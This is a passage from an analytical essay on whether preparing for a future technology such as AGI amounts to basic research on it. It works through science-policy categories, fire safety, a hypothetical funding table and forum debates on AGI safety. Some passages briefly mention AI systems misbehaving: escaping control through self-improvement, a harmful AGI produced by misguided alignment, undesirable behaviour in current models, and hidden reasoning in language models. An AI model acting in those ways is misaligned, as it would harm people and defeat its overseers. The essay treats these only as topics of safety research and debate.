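# Is preparing for a future technology the same activity as basic research on it?

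## What counts as preparation and what counts as basic research

Preparation for a future technology is anything people do before the technology exists to make its arrival less harmful. Basic research is work done to learn how something functions, without a particular application in mind. When the technology is far off, the two can look much alike, because both involve trying to understand an unsolved problem. Some people conclude that they are the same activity, and that anyone who wants to be ready for an invention should simply do or fund the science behind it. The question of whether they are the same arises in science policy whenever people worry about a machine or an organism that nobody can make yet.

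Suppose a foundation has ten million dollars, and its trustees fear a machine that nobody can yet build. They could pay theorists to work out how such a machine would function, engineers to design protection against it, or lawyers to draft rules for its makers. They could also leave the money in the bank until someone has a prototype. One adviser tells them that most of these options aren't really available, because nobody can guard against something that nobody understands, so money for protection can only pay for finding out how the machine works. (Yarrow Bouchard argued along these lines in a 2025 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a hypothetical AI system able to do most intellectual work that people can do.) To judge this advice, the trustees need to know which activities count as preparation and which count as basic research, and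 both terms are less clear than they sound.

### Kinds of research

Governments that measure their research spending mostly use definitions from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body for economic policy and statistics. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* divides research and development into three types. Basic research is experimental or theoretical work done mainly to gain new knowledge about the foundations of phenomena and observable facts, with no particular application in view. Applied research is also done to gain new knowledge, but with a specific practical objective. Experimental development uses knowledge from research and practical experience, and adds to it, to create or improve products or processes.

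In the OECD's farming examples, investigating genome changes in plants to understand their effects on the plant is basic research. Searching wild potato genomes for genes that resist blight, in order to transfer them to crop potatoes, is applied research. Developing a gene-editing tool from existing knowledge of how enzymes edit DNA is experimental development.

The main criterion is how people expect to use the results. It also helps to ask how soon the project is likely to lead to something applicable, and how wide a range of fields could apply it. Two laboratories could therefore run the same procedure on the same plants and be classified differently in the statistics, because they intend to use the results differently. The OECD admits that there is rarely a clear separation within an organisation. The same staff in the same unit may do all three types of work, and the search for a treatment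 for an epidemic disease may be both basic and applied research.

The OECD also divides basic research into "pure" work, which people do only to advance knowledge, and "oriented" work, which they do in the expectation that it will yield a broad base of knowledge for solving recognised or expected problems, including future ones. This distinction matters a good deal to the trustees. When a foundation is afraid of the machine and so pays theorists to study how it would function, their work looks like oriented basic research.

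In *Pasteur's Quadrant*, the political scientist Donald Stokes (1997) argued that it is a mistake to sort research along a line from basic to applied. He traced this habit to Vannevar Bush, who ran the American research effort in the Second World War and whose 1945 report *Science: The Endless Frontier* shaped science policy for decades. Bush wrote that scientists perform basic research without thought of practical ends. Stokes points out in *Completing the Bush Model* that Bush identified basic research by its attempt to find general physical and natural laws, and did not mean the remark about practical ends as a definition. But many readers took that remark as a definition, and inferred that the wish to understand is in tension with the wish to be useful.

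Louis Pasteur is a counterexample to the idea that all research falls on a single line from basic to applied. He wanted to understand disease and fermentation at the most fundamental level, and he founded much of microbiology in the process. He also wanted to deal with sick silkworms, anthrax in sheep and cattle, cholera in chickens, rabies in people, and spoiled milk, wine and vinegar. According to Stokes, every study the mature Pasteur did was applied. His work therefore belongs at both ends of the line, which is impossible for a single point. Stokes proposed bending the line ninety degrees at its middle to make two axes, so that research can be classified separately by whether it seeks fundamental understanding and whether it aims at practical use.

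| | No practical use in view | Practical use in view |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | Pure basic research (Niels Bohr, on the structure of the atom) | Use-inspired basic research (Pasteur) |
| **Does not seek it** | Stokes gives this box no name, but says it is not empty | Pure applied research (Thomas Edison) |

Stokes puts Edison in the box for purely applied research because Edison didn't try to explain what he found. When Edison heated a filament in a vacuum, he saw an effect that now bears his name, wrote it in his notebook and went back to electric lighting. Stokes remarks, crediting the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, that Edison might have shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the electron if he had stopped to ask what the effect meant.

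Stokes's second objection to Bush's picture, in which discoveries flow from pure science to technology, was that technology sometimes comes first and gives science its subject. Irving Langmuir won his Nobel Prize for explaining the physics of surfaces, which he became curious about because General Electric was manufacturing electronic components with surfaces no scientist had seen before. Stokes preferred to think of understanding and technical know-how as two loosely coupled trajectories, each of which sometimes influences the other. Part of the basic research on a future machine may therefore have nothing to study until somebody builds the machine.

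Stokes showed that one project can aim at both understanding and use, but we can still ask which of these aims any project has. The distinction between basic and applied research therefore seems worth keeping for this report, though some writers would drop it altogether, as in the article *RIP: The Basic/Applied Research Dichotomy* in the American policy magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*.

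His category of use-inspired basic research also keeps the definitions from settling the question. On a strict reading of the OECD's wording, a study of anthrax that aims to save sheep is applied research, however deep it goes. Basic research on this reading has no use in view, while preparation always aims to reduce harm, so no project could be both. The claim that they are the same activity would then be false by definition. If use-inspired basic research counts as basic, the claim could be true, and we can test it against cases.

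### Forms of preparation

Preparation includes more than research. In *Preparedness* (2017), the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) defines preparedness as the knowledge and capacities that governments, organisations, communities and individuals develop to anticipate, respond to and recover from disasters. Its examples include contingency plans, stockpiles of equipment, arrangements for evacuation and public information, training and field exercises, supported by institutions, laws and budgets.

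UNDRR is concerned with "likely, imminent or current" disasters, though, and a machine that nobody can build may not pose a disaster of any of these kinds. The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* is closer to the trustees' situation. It has five elements: building values into the innovation process, foresight and technology assessment, stakeholder and public involvement, adaptable regulation, and international cooperation on science and norms.

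Most of what people could do about a technology that does not exist yet falls under six headings. The statistical rules in the Frascati Manual can be used to judge how much of each is research.

- **Studying failures.** Investigators find out how earlier or similar devices went wrong. The OECD treats a routine autopsy as medical practice and a special investigation of deaths, to establish the side effects of a cancer treatment, as research.
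- **Building defences.** Engineers make something that blocks or limits the harm. The OECD counts the creation of original encryption techniques as research and development, but not the use of standard ones. Filling a warehouse with protective equipment involves no research at all.
- **Writing rules.** Legislators and standards bodies decide what makers may do and what they must test. Legal advice and close support for legislation fall outside research. Studies that give decision-makers a thorough knowledge of some natural or social phenomenon fall inside it.
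- **Training people.** Inspectors, operators and emergency crews learn what to do. The OECD excludes vocational training, though it may include the invention of a new training method.
- **Setting up institutions.** Somebody has to hold the authority, the budget and the telephone numbers. The OECD does not count even the distribution of research grants as research, so the trustees' own work is not research even if every dollar goes to physicists.
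- **Deciding not to build.** A laboratory or a government can postpone the machine, or give it up. This is easy to forget because it leaves no product behind, and there is nothing in it for a statistician to classify except the studies that informed the decision.

Safety work is the part of preparation that studies how a technology could cause harm and how to prevent it. Most of it falls under the first two headings, but some falls under the third, when rule-makers have to find out what to require.

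### Three claims that sound alike

When people say that preparing for a technology "just is" doing the science, they may mean any of three things.

The *identity claim* is that preparing for a technology and doing basic research on it are the same activity. The weaker *dependence claim* is that preparation needs results that only basic research can supply. The *priority claim* is that money and effort should go to basic research first and to preparation later.

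The claim that preparation is the same activity as basic research is easily confused in conversation with the claim that preparation depends on it. Training inspectors, for example, is plainly not basic research. A defender of the identity claim might reply that training for an unknown machine has no content until research supplies some. That may well be right, but it shows that the training depends on the research, which is still a separate activity. The defender could instead limit the identity claim to safety work and exclude the training, which would preserve the claim but make it narrower.

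The priority claim is incompatible with the identity claim, because ranking one activity above another requires two activities. Priority also does not follow from dependence. Preparation might depend on basic research that others already fully fund, in which case the trustees' extra ten million would do more elsewhere. It might also need only a few of the results, or need them only at the end. And someone could reject dependence but still accept priority because they think science is a better use of money in general.

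### Fire doors and the chemistry of combustion

Fire doors show how the dependence claim can be true while the identity claim is false. A fire door holds back flames and smoke long enough for people to get out. Devon and Somerset Fire and Rescue Service, in *Fire doors*, warns that a door that is missing vital components or was installed incorrectly could fail in less than five minutes. It advises owners to check that the doors close properly and fit their frames, replace defective seals, set up a procedure for reporting faults, hire qualified installers, and train staff not to prop the doors open. English law requires owners to maintain the doors. The London Fire Brigade, in *Fire doors*, calls six-monthly checks essential in hotels. In residential buildings with storeys above 11 metres, it asks for quarterly checks of the doors in common areas and annual checks of flat entrances. None of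 this work is chemistry, and the Devon service says that "anyone can spot a faulty fire door".

Yet fire protection as a whole does rest on chemistry. What a door has to withstand depends on how fast the contents of the room behind it give off heat, and for a long time this was hard to measure in a large fire. In 1917, W. M. Thornton reported that when organic gases and liquids burn completely, they release nearly the same amount of heat per unit of oxygen consumed. *Estimation of Rate of Heat Release by Means of Oxygen Consumption Measurements*, a retrospective from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recounts how fire researchers applied this some sixty years later. They saw that they could collect the smoke under an exhaust hood, measure how much oxygen was missing from it, and calculate the heat instead of measuring it directly.

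The arithmetic is short. Clayton Huggett, who checked the assumption in detail, put the constant at about 13.1 kilojoules per gram of oxygen, give or take 5 per cent, so that

heat release rate ≈ 13.1 kJ/g × grams of oxygen consumed per second.

A burning armchair that uses 50 grams of oxygen a second gives off roughly 650 kilowatts of heat. Manufacturers and regulators now use this method of calculating heat from oxygen use to make products such as mattresses safer, according to NIST.

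People who want to predict what a burning room will do need a general fact about combustion, so the dependence claim holds for that part of preparation. The identity claim fails, because a caretaker who removes the wedge from under a door is preparing for a fire without studying combustion. The caretaker doesn't need Thornton's work either, so anyone who claims that preparation depends on basic research ought to say which part of preparation they mean.

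But the fire researchers of the 1970s worked out the regularity independently of Thornton, from the energies of chemical reactions. Huggett found the 1917 paper only later, when searching the literature. The researchers needed the result, but they would have had it even if nobody had funded Thornton's work.

### What would count as evidence

The claim that preparation and basic research are the same activity should be judged by aims and experiments. Suppose one scientist wants only to understand a technology and another wants only to prevent its harms. If both would choose the same experiments, run them in the same way and stop at the same point, that supports the claim. Every experiment that only one of them would run weakens it. Shared aims alone are weak evidence, since two people can both want a safe machine and do quite different work. Shared staff or premises are even weaker evidence.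 In a university hospital, the same people teach, treat patients and do research, but the OECD counts these as separate activities.

The dependence claim requires that preparation use the results of basic research. A supporter should be able to name a protective measure and the finding it relies on, and show that without the finding the measure would have failed or never occurred to anyone. The word "only" in the claim also needs support. If engineers could have got the same finding by trial and error, or by testing a finished device, then preparation needed the finding but not basic research. A defence that worked before anyone could explain why would count against the claim, at least for that defence.

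The priority claim is about budgets, so finding that one grant paid for both kinds of work is not enough to settle it. The trustees would need to know what an extra dollar buys in each, and when. The useful evidence is a record of cases in which somebody paid for protection early. It would show what the money bought, how much of it was spent guarding against a machine that turned out differently than expected, and whether the same sum spent a few years later would have bought more or come too late.

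## The argument that the two activities are one

The adviser told the trustees that money for protection can only pay for finding out how the machine works. This is a short version of an argument that Yarrow Bouchard made in December 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their money and careers, some of whom fund or carry out safety work on AGI. In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, Bouchard (2025) told them that AGI was nowhere near and urged them to rethink their belief that it was close. The comments soon turned to whether anybody could usefully prepare for AGI. Bouchard thought it "highly suspect" to claim that people can do anything meaningful about AGI now if it needs new science and nobody knows what that science is.

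Later in the thread she went further. Doing basic science and reducing the risk of a catastrophe, she wrote, "collapse into the same thing" for anyone who doesn't assume a good deal about how AGI will work, and she doesn't think such assumptions can be justified. By a theory she means an account of how the mind works, and so of how a machine might come to think. She didn't number her steps, but there are four of them:

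1. Whether a technology is dangerous, when the danger will come and what anyone can do about it all depend on which theory of the technology is correct.
2. Nobody knows which theory is correct, and there are a great many candidates.
3. Precautions designed around a wrong theory do nothing, or make matters worse.
4. Only basic research can find out which theory is correct.

On her view, then, people who want to prepare have to do basic research, because there is no other way to prepare.

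She worries that wrong theories could do harm as well as waste money. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. She says that if researchers devise alignment techniques under today's mistaken theory, those techniques could, for all anyone knows, turn an otherwise benevolent AGI murderous. Under another of her posts, she compared current spending on AGI safety to paying philosophers in the 1920s to think about social media addiction, before anyone had built a proper computer. The philosophers would certainly have struggled, but slot machines already existed, and a rule against hooking children on a product would not have required a theory of computing.

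### The universe that might end

Bouchard illustrates the argument with a thought experiment from physics. Suppose that, because of fundamental physics, the universe might spontaneously end, and that there may be some way to prevent it. We want to know whether the danger is real, how soon it would strike and what to do about it. She says the answers all depend on which fundamental theory is correct. One candidate is string theory, which treats particles as the vibrations of tiny strings. It has half a dozen versions, and the number of variations that could describe our universe could be 10^500, 10^272,000 or even infinite. Many physicists think string theory is misconceived, and some of them offer rival theories.

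Bouchard can't see what someone given 10 billion dollars to save the universe would spend it on, except the same basic physics that other people are already funding.

Most ordinary preparation, such as building shelters or training inspectors, is useless against the danger she has picked, the end of the universe. People can't choose to prevent that, but the trustees' machine will exist only if people make it. A government can therefore prevent the harm by stopping them, without first knowing which theory of the machine is correct. That may still be a bad idea, because it also gives up whatever good the machine would have done.

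The first premise is also doubtful as a general rule about physics. When people worried that particle colliders might destroy the Earth, physicists based part of their answer on cosmic rays, which had been causing similar collisions for a very long time.

Bouchard's own forecasts also don't fit well with the premise. In *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard (2025) put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at significantly less than 1 in 1,000, partly because she thinks current AI systems learn slowly and inefficiently and that making them larger won't fix this. That is a judgment about when AGI will arrive, and she reached it without the correct theory of AGI. David Mathers, a commenter who works as a professional forecaster, similarly objected that if nobody can predict technology years ahead, nobody should be very confident that AGI is far off. She replied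 that her figure is only a subjective guess and that such guesses have little value. Yet a very low probability was the first of her three main points about precaution and AGI.

### What each premise would support

Even if all four premises were true, they would support different claims.

| Premise | What it would support if true |
|---|---|
| The danger, its timing and the remedy all depend on the correct theory | Part of the dependence claim: preparation needs a certain result |
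| The correct theory is unknown and the candidates are many | None of the three claims by itself; it only establishes that the result is still missing |
| Precautions built on a wrong theory are useless or harmful | The priority claim: research first, precautions afterwards |
| Only basic research can find the correct theory | The rest of the dependence claim, namely the word "only" |

Together, the premises would show that preparation depends on basic research and that basic research should come first, but the right-hand column doesn't include the claim that the two are the same activity. At most, the premises support a temporary version of that claim, in which basic research is the only preparation worth paying for until someone finds the correct theory. After that, engineers and lawyers start their work, and preparation is no longer the same activity as basic research. Bouchard seems to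 accept this, since she says that money for safety research will buy far more once the science is further along, which would make no sense if safety research were the same thing as the science.

The temporary version would still be enough for the adviser, because if it were true, the trustees should give all of their ten million dollars to theorists, or wait. So the premises about the number of theories and the effect of wrong ones are worth examining more closely.

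### How many theories are there?

Bouchard says in one comment that there are at least five proposed routes to AGI, and in another that there are at least six theories of how the mind works, leaving aside the many people who say we just don't know. She also imagines paying many experts to spend a year writing one- or two-page descriptions of every distinct and halfway plausible theory they could think of. She asks whether grouping the similar ones would leave a handful or thousands.

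Her other method is mathematical. If 100 bits of information are enough to summarise the correct theory, she writes, then there are 10,000 possible theories. This is a mistake. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so each additional bit doubles the number of possibilities that you can tell apart:

2^100 ≈ 1.3 × 10^30.

That is roughly 13 followed by 29 zeros. The figure of 10,000 may have come from squaring 100 by mistake. Telling 10,000 theories apart takes only 14 bits. The correction seems to help her, since she wants the number to be large. She admits that these thought experiments are ridiculous and that she only means to convey that the space of ideas is big.

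It is too easy to get a big number this way. A computer uses 100 bits to store about twelve letters of ordinary text, and most strings of that length don't describe any theory, so 1.3 × 10^30 is only an upper limit. Theories can also differ in ways that don't matter. If you add a hundred yes-or-no details to a single theory of the machine, such as whether the casing is grey and whether the programmers indent with tabs, you get 1.3 × 10^30 theories that all call for the same precautions.

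### Counting theories by what they tell you to do

The trustees need to know how many different choices the theories support. If they can take one of two precautions or do nothing, the theories fall into at most three groups according to which choice is best (leaving ties aside), no matter how many theories there are.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the trustees consider five theories of how the machine will work equally likely, and that without any precaution the machine does 100 units of harm on each theory. The trustees have enough money to fund one of two precautions. The first is *isolation*, which means testing every prototype in a sealed building with no connection to the outside. The second is a *filter*, which removes dangerous material from the text the machine learns from.

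| How the machine works | Harm with no precaution | Harm with isolation | Harm with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| It learns from text | 100 | 60 | 10 |
| It learns by trial and error | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| It follows rules that programmers write | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| It is a copy of a scanned brain | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| It learns how to behave from company | 100 | 110 | 150 |
| **Average** | **100** | **70** | **92** |

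The filter works very well if the machine learns from text, but it is useless for most other designs. Bouchard fears cases like the last design, a machine that learns manners by mixing with people. Such a machine gets worse if it is isolated, and worse still if it never meets an example of bad conduct. Even so, isolation reduces the expected harm from 100 to 70, and the trustees can order it today without knowing which theory is correct.

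Dividing the theory about programmers' rules into a million variants, one for each way of writing the rules, doesn't change the averages, because the variants share the theory's one-in-five chance. The averages would change only if the trustees gave every variant as much weight as each of the other theories, and then their decision would depend on how finely somebody had happened to divide the theories.

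Research still has value in this example. If the trustees knew the correct theory before choosing, they would pick the filter for a machine that learns from text, nothing for one that learns from company, and isolation for the rest. The expected harm would then be (10 + 60 + 60 + 60 + 100) ÷ 5 = 58. So isolation reduces expected harm by 30 units now, and knowing the correct theory would reduce it by another 12.

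Those 12 units come entirely from finding out whether the machine learns from text, from company or in some other way. The trustees would choose isolation whether it works by trial and error, by written rules or by a copied brain, so they don't need to know which. For a scientist who wants to understand thinking machines, which of the three it is may be the most interesting question in the field. The scientist would run an experiment to settle it and the trustees wouldn't, which counts against the claim that the two activities are the same.

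Bouchard could fairly object to the table. It contains a precaution that helps on four theories out of five, and she doubts that we know of any such precaution. Suppose instead that every precaution fits exactly one theory. It removes all 100 units of harm if that theory is correct, and adds *d* units if any other theory is. With *n* equally likely theories, the expected benefit is

100/*n* − *d*(*n* − 1)/*n*,

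which is positive only if *d* is less than 100/(*n* − 1). With five theories, the precaution is worth having as long as its side effects stay below 25 units. With a million theories, they have to stay below about 0.0001. In this situation the number of theories matters a great deal, and with 10^30 of them the trustees should leave the precaution alone.

She could also object to the averages, since she thinks nobody can put sensible probabilities on theories of the mind. Without probabilities, the trustees can't say that isolation is better overall than doing nothing, because isolation does harm if the machine learns from company. They could defend only the smaller number of precautions that do no harm on any theory they consider credible.

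So the disagreement is about whether any precautions work across many theories and seldom backfire. Counting the theories won't settle this. Someone has to check which assumptions about the machine each precaution depends on.

### Replies in the thread

Some of the people who answered Bouchard on the forum thought she was ignoring unlikely dangers. The philosopher Richard Chappell asked whether she was assuming that we should plan only for the most likely future. He pointed out that this rule would be disastrous in aviation safety, nuclear safety and insurance. Bouchard answered that she wasn't assuming this. She does think near-term AGI is very unlikely. But while an airline's insurer knows what a crash is, she thinks we know too little about how people will build AGI to prepare for it usefully.

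Mathers asked why doing science would help us to prepare if AI systems today are too different from AGI for anyone to learn about AGI by studying them. If they are similar enough, he argued, safety researchers can learn from them too, and there is no need to wait. He also complained that Bouchard kept switching between two positions. Sometimes she seemed to say that nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so the best preparation is ordinary science. At other times she seemed to say that we know it is far off, so there is no point in doing science to prepare for it now.

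Bouchard answered that research on current models may teach us about those models, but hardly anything about AGI. Her example was symbolic AI, the older approach in which programmers represent knowledge as symbols and write rules for manipulating them. She doubted that anyone thinks we would know meaningfully more about AGI today if people had spent 100 or 1,000 times as much on symbolic AI thirty years ago.

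This example weakens her case, because much of the research on symbolic AI was basic research. If a thousandfold increase in it would have taught us almost nothing about AGI, then basic research on a wrong theory can be as wasteful as safety work on a wrong theory, and the trustees can't tell in advance which theorists to fund. She could partly answer this by pointing out that scientists who pursue a wrong theory sometimes find out that it is wrong, which narrows the search, while people who build a safeguard on the same theory may never test it. That is a reason to give some of the money to research, but it doesn't show that safeguards are worthless in the meantime.

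A commenter called Mjreard objected that Bouchard had misdescribed what people who prepare for AGI actually do. According to Mjreard, most of it is work of the following kinds, and they differ a lot in how much they assume about the machine:

- **Measuring what AI systems can do**, as the research organisation METR does. People can set a system a task and watch the result without knowing how the system works, so this assumes very little.
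- **Company policies on dangerous abilities.** Developers test each new model for such abilities, propose countermeasures and set out a case for its safety. A rule like this would apply to a copied brain as well as to a chatbot.
- **Research on monitoring computing power and controlling chip exports.** This is useful if AGI needs large numbers of specialised chips. If it turns out to run on a laptop, the controls won't catch it.
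- **Interpretability**, the study of what happens inside a neural network. It assumes that AGI will be a neural network, or at least contain one.
- **Tests for undesirable behaviour in current models.** The results carry over only if later systems misbehave in similar ways.

Bouchard replied that most scientifically sound work of this kind isn't about AGI, and that most of the work about AGI isn't sound. She accepted METR's graph of the length of tasks AI systems can complete as a set of narrow measurements, but objected to people using it to predict the arrival of AGI. She may be right about the graph, but her objection doesn't count against a policy of testing every new model before release. That policy involves no prediction about AGI, and it doesn't have to be about AGI to apply to the first AGI that somebody builds.

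Mathers also listed seven recent grants for AI safety and governance from a large funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). They included grants for new ways to assess AI systems for risky abilities, a university study of hidden reasoning in language models, and a workshop on governance. Leaving aside the governance grants, he couldn't see why she thought this wasn't science. She answered that the research was probably relevant to at most one of the five or more routes to AGI. So both were willing to fund research, but they disagreed about whether this particular research would turn out to be relevant.

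### Earlier versions

People had been making parts of this argument for at least fifteen years, although they didn't all mean the same thing by it. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), Ben Goertzel, who builds experimental AGI software, criticised the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied AGI safety. He had once held the title of director of research there. The institute's "scary idea" was that anyone who moves towards advanced AGI without a provably non-dangerous design will very probably end the human race. Goertzel agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity, but he had seen no careful argument that it was likely to.

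He also doubted that a proof of safety was feasible. A proof about a real computer relies on our current understanding of physics, which physicists revise, and nobody knows how to turn "friendly to humans" into a goal precise enough for mathematics. He proposed that researchers instead build early AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, study their ethics as well as their thinking, and develop a theory from those experiments. Humanity could then decide whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology.

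Goertzel's proposal sounds like Bouchard's, but he wanted people to build things. In the OECD's terms, a robot butler is closer to experimental development than to basic research, so if he is right, preparation depends on prototypes and the trustees should fund engineers. He also thought some protection could come before the theory. He worried more about malicious people getting hold of early AGI systems than about a machine suddenly improving itself beyond control, and he wanted people to think hard about the risk of misuse and protect against it as necessary.

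Two years later Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, stated the dependence claim about as strongly as anyone has. He did so in Muehlhauser and Wang (2012), *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*, a debate with Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute. Muehlhauser wanted to speed up research on AI safety and slow down research that makes AI more capable. Wang thought this was the wrong way round. In his view, an intelligent system's goals change as it adapts to its experience, so no designer can fix them at the start. He argued that making such a system safe therefore mostly means educating it, which requires a good understanding of how it works. If we don't know how to build an AGI, he concluded, "there is no chance for us to know how to make it safe". Like Goertzel, he expected people to learn most of what they needed by interacting with "baby AGIs".

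Muehlhauser replied that some safety research will plausibly be useful for almost any design of AGI. His example was extracting coherent preferences from human beings, so that we know which goals or limits to give a machine. This is the same point as counting theories by what they tell you to do. Wang argued that a notion of AGI broad enough to cover every design is too broad to yield any useful conclusion. If a machine's goals change with experience, knowing exactly what people want may be of limited use, because the machine won't keep following the goals it started with. The research Muehlhauser described might therefore help under many theories of AGI but do little under Wang's.

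But Wang's own reasoning shows that someone can derive a precaution from a theory before anyone has built the machine. He inferred from his view of intelligence that people should control what a young AGI experiences. He may be wrong about intelligence, and he offered no guarantee even if he was right, but he was preparing in a small way for something that didn't exist.

Muehlhauser also challenged Wang's statement that higher safety can come only from more research on all related topics. He asked whether Wang would say the same about bird flu and want scientists to make the H5N1 virus deadlier to humans for the sake of safety. He said he wasn't broadly comparing AGI research to supervirus research, but the example shows a gap in the argument for putting research first. If we are so ignorant that any precaution might backfire, then research might backfire too, for instance by helping someone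 build AGI sooner.

James Fodor made a historical version of the argument in *Critique of Superintelligence*, a five-part essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2018. The essay responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines that far exceed human abilities. In Part 1, Fodor attributes to Bostrom and his readers the premise, among others, that work on AI safety has a non-trivial chance of noticeably reducing the probability of disaster. He found this grossly implausible. He knew of no significant technology whose behaviour people had accurately predicted, and whose safety they had ensured, before they developed it.

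One good counterexample would refute a claim like that, and the codes that cryptographers have designed to withstand future quantum computers are an obvious place to look. Fodor also asks for accurate prediction and ensured safety, a higher standard than the disputed premise, which was that safety work might noticeably lower the risk. A commenter pointed out that early work can help without providing a guarantee, and suggested that people have seldom tried to make a technology safe in advance, which would explain the shortage of successes.

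Fodor answered that he couldn't see how anyone could understand a technology well enough to control it without understanding it well enough to build it, though he conceded that this wasn't decisive. In ordinary life, people do control things they couldn't build, as zookeepers do when they keep a tiger in an enclosure. Fodor might reasonably reply that zookeepers have had plenty of tigers to observe. But then they needed a chance to watch the animal, as Goertzel and Wang wanted to watch their early AGIs, rather than knowledge of how to build one.

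Elsewhere in the essay, Fodor argues that funders can do little to change the order in which major discoveries arrive. Different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests to him that a breakthrough comes when the ideas it depends on are ready, and that extra money mostly buys minor improvements. He was objecting to another of Bostrom's proposals, differential technological development, which means speeding up some technologies and holding back others to change which arrives first. But his argument also counts against the adviser's plan. If Fodor is right, the trustees' ten million dollars won't bring the correct theory of the machine much closer.

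## What can be known about an invention before it exists

Bouchard argued that people can't usefully prepare for AGI because nobody knows which of many theories about it is correct. Philosophers have a more general argument, which would apply even if there were only one theory. Anyone who could say today exactly what somebody will invent in twenty years would already have invented it. So nobody can foresee a real invention, and it is hard to see how people could prepare for what they can't foresee.

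### Tomorrow's knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper set out one version in a preface of 1957 to *The Poverty of Historicism*, his book against the belief that history follows laws by which we can foretell it. The preface also opens the Spanish edition, Popper (1972), *La miseria del historicismo*. His argument has five steps:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
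2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So we cannot predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of historical development that yields forecasts as theoretical physics does.
5. So people who study society in order to make such forecasts have set themselves an impossible goal.

The argument depends almost entirely on its second step. Popper found that step convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow" (the English wording quoted in the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*). An article in Mises Wire, a libertarian online magazine, explains that predicting a piece of future knowledge would be contradictory, because we would then have it now and it wouldn't be future knowledge.

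People can know some things about a discovery in advance, though not its content. A government that plans a census for next year knows that it will learn how many people live in the country, and roughly when, but it doesn't yet know the number.

Popper admitted that the short version isn't a proof. He published a longer version elsewhere, which he said showed that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. By the time the predictor has worked them out, it is too late for a prediction. He also said that the argument doesn't refute every kind of social prediction. Economists, for example, can still test a theory by predicting that certain things will happen under certain conditions. The argument rules out forecasts of historical events only to the extent that new knowledge may influence those events.

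Much preparation relies on conditional predictions. A town that keeps its chemical works away from the school predicts that if there is an explosion, people farther away will suffer less. It can do this without expecting an explosion. Likewise, the trustees need to know only what would probably happen if someone built the machine, not whether anyone will. New knowledge could upset that forecast too. Somebody might find a cheap defence after the trustees had paid for an expensive one, though anyone who buys something early takes that risk.

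### The wheel

In *After Virtue*, the moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre borrows an example from Popper in which two people are talking in the Old Stone Age. One predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and the other asks what a wheel is. The first struggles to describe a rim, spokes, a hub and perhaps an axle, then stops, aghast, because he realizes that nobody is going to invent the wheel now that he has invented it by describing it.

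Written out in steps, the argument is this:

1. To predict an invention, you have to say what it is.
2. To say what a wheel is, you have to describe its parts and how they fit together.
3. Whoever describes a wheel in this way has invented it.
4. The invention is then no longer in the future, so you haven't predicted it.
5. The same is true of any invention that consists essentially in working out a radically new concept.

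Only the second step needs a complete description of the invention. MacIntyre doesn't state this step separately but introduces it in his example, when the speaker answers the question by listing parts. The speaker could instead have said that a wheel will let one person move a load that now takes ten. Saying this would tell the listener what to expect without inventing anything, and the description would fit a sledge or a tame ox equally well.

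The third step is also weaker than it looks. After the conversation, there is only a description of a wheel, and somebody still has to find the wood and carve it. With other inventions, this has taken decades. Physicists described quantum computers long before they could build useful ones. Even if describing a machine counts as inventing it, people can still prepare between the invention and the first working example.

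MacIntyre limits his conclusion to *radically* new concepts because of an objection about Jules Verne, who wrote about flying machines before they existed. MacIntyre answers that a flying machine only combines two existing concepts, a machine and a bird. He adds that Verne merely foretold flying machines, without rational grounds for predicting them.

This exception seems large enough to include the trustees' machine, since a machine that thinks combines a machine and a thinker. MacIntyre combines the two himself later in the same chapter. He supposes that people will one day build mobile computers that exchange information, compete, cooperate and make decisions, and he sees no reason why they shouldn't. He then argues that these computers would be unable to predict decisions they had not yet made, and would be vulnerable to power failures. He therefore inferred two of the machine's weaknesses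 before anyone could build it.

MacIntyre's second argument comes from mathematics. He thinks the logician Alonzo Church showed that no program could pick out even some of the unproven statements that mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. But Church showed that no mechanical procedure can decide *every* statement of arithmetic, and this program only has to be right about some. It could list additions of hundred-digit numbers that nobody has done yet. Mathematicians also often know what they want to prove long before they can prove it. Pierre de Fermat wrote down his last theorem in the 1630s, his son published it in 1670, and Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. Nobody could have predicted the full proof without producing it, but mathematicians knew for more than 300 years which statement it would prove.

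### Four levels of description

People can describe an invention at four levels of detail, and MacIntyre's argument works only at the last.

| Level | Wheel | Space rocket |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the world | Trade in heavy goods over longer distances | Weapons that can reach any country; people on the Moon |
| Function | Moves a load without dragging it | Carries cargo above the atmosphere |
| Physical principle | Rolling meets less resistance than sliding | Throwing mass backwards pushes the vehicle forwards |
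| Detailed design | Rim, spokes, hub, axle | Tanks, pumps, nozzles, seals |

The levels are partly independent. People can know the function without knowing the principle, like those who watched birds and wished to fly. They can also know the principle and be wrong about the effect.

Spaceflight is a good test because somebody worked out the principle so early. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for the speed a rocket can reach. A rocket moves by throwing its exhaust backwards, and each kilogram it throws out adds a little speed. As the rocket burns fuel it gets lighter, so the later kilograms add more speed than the earlier ones. Adding up all these small gains, and ignoring gravity and air resistance, gives

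final speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass),

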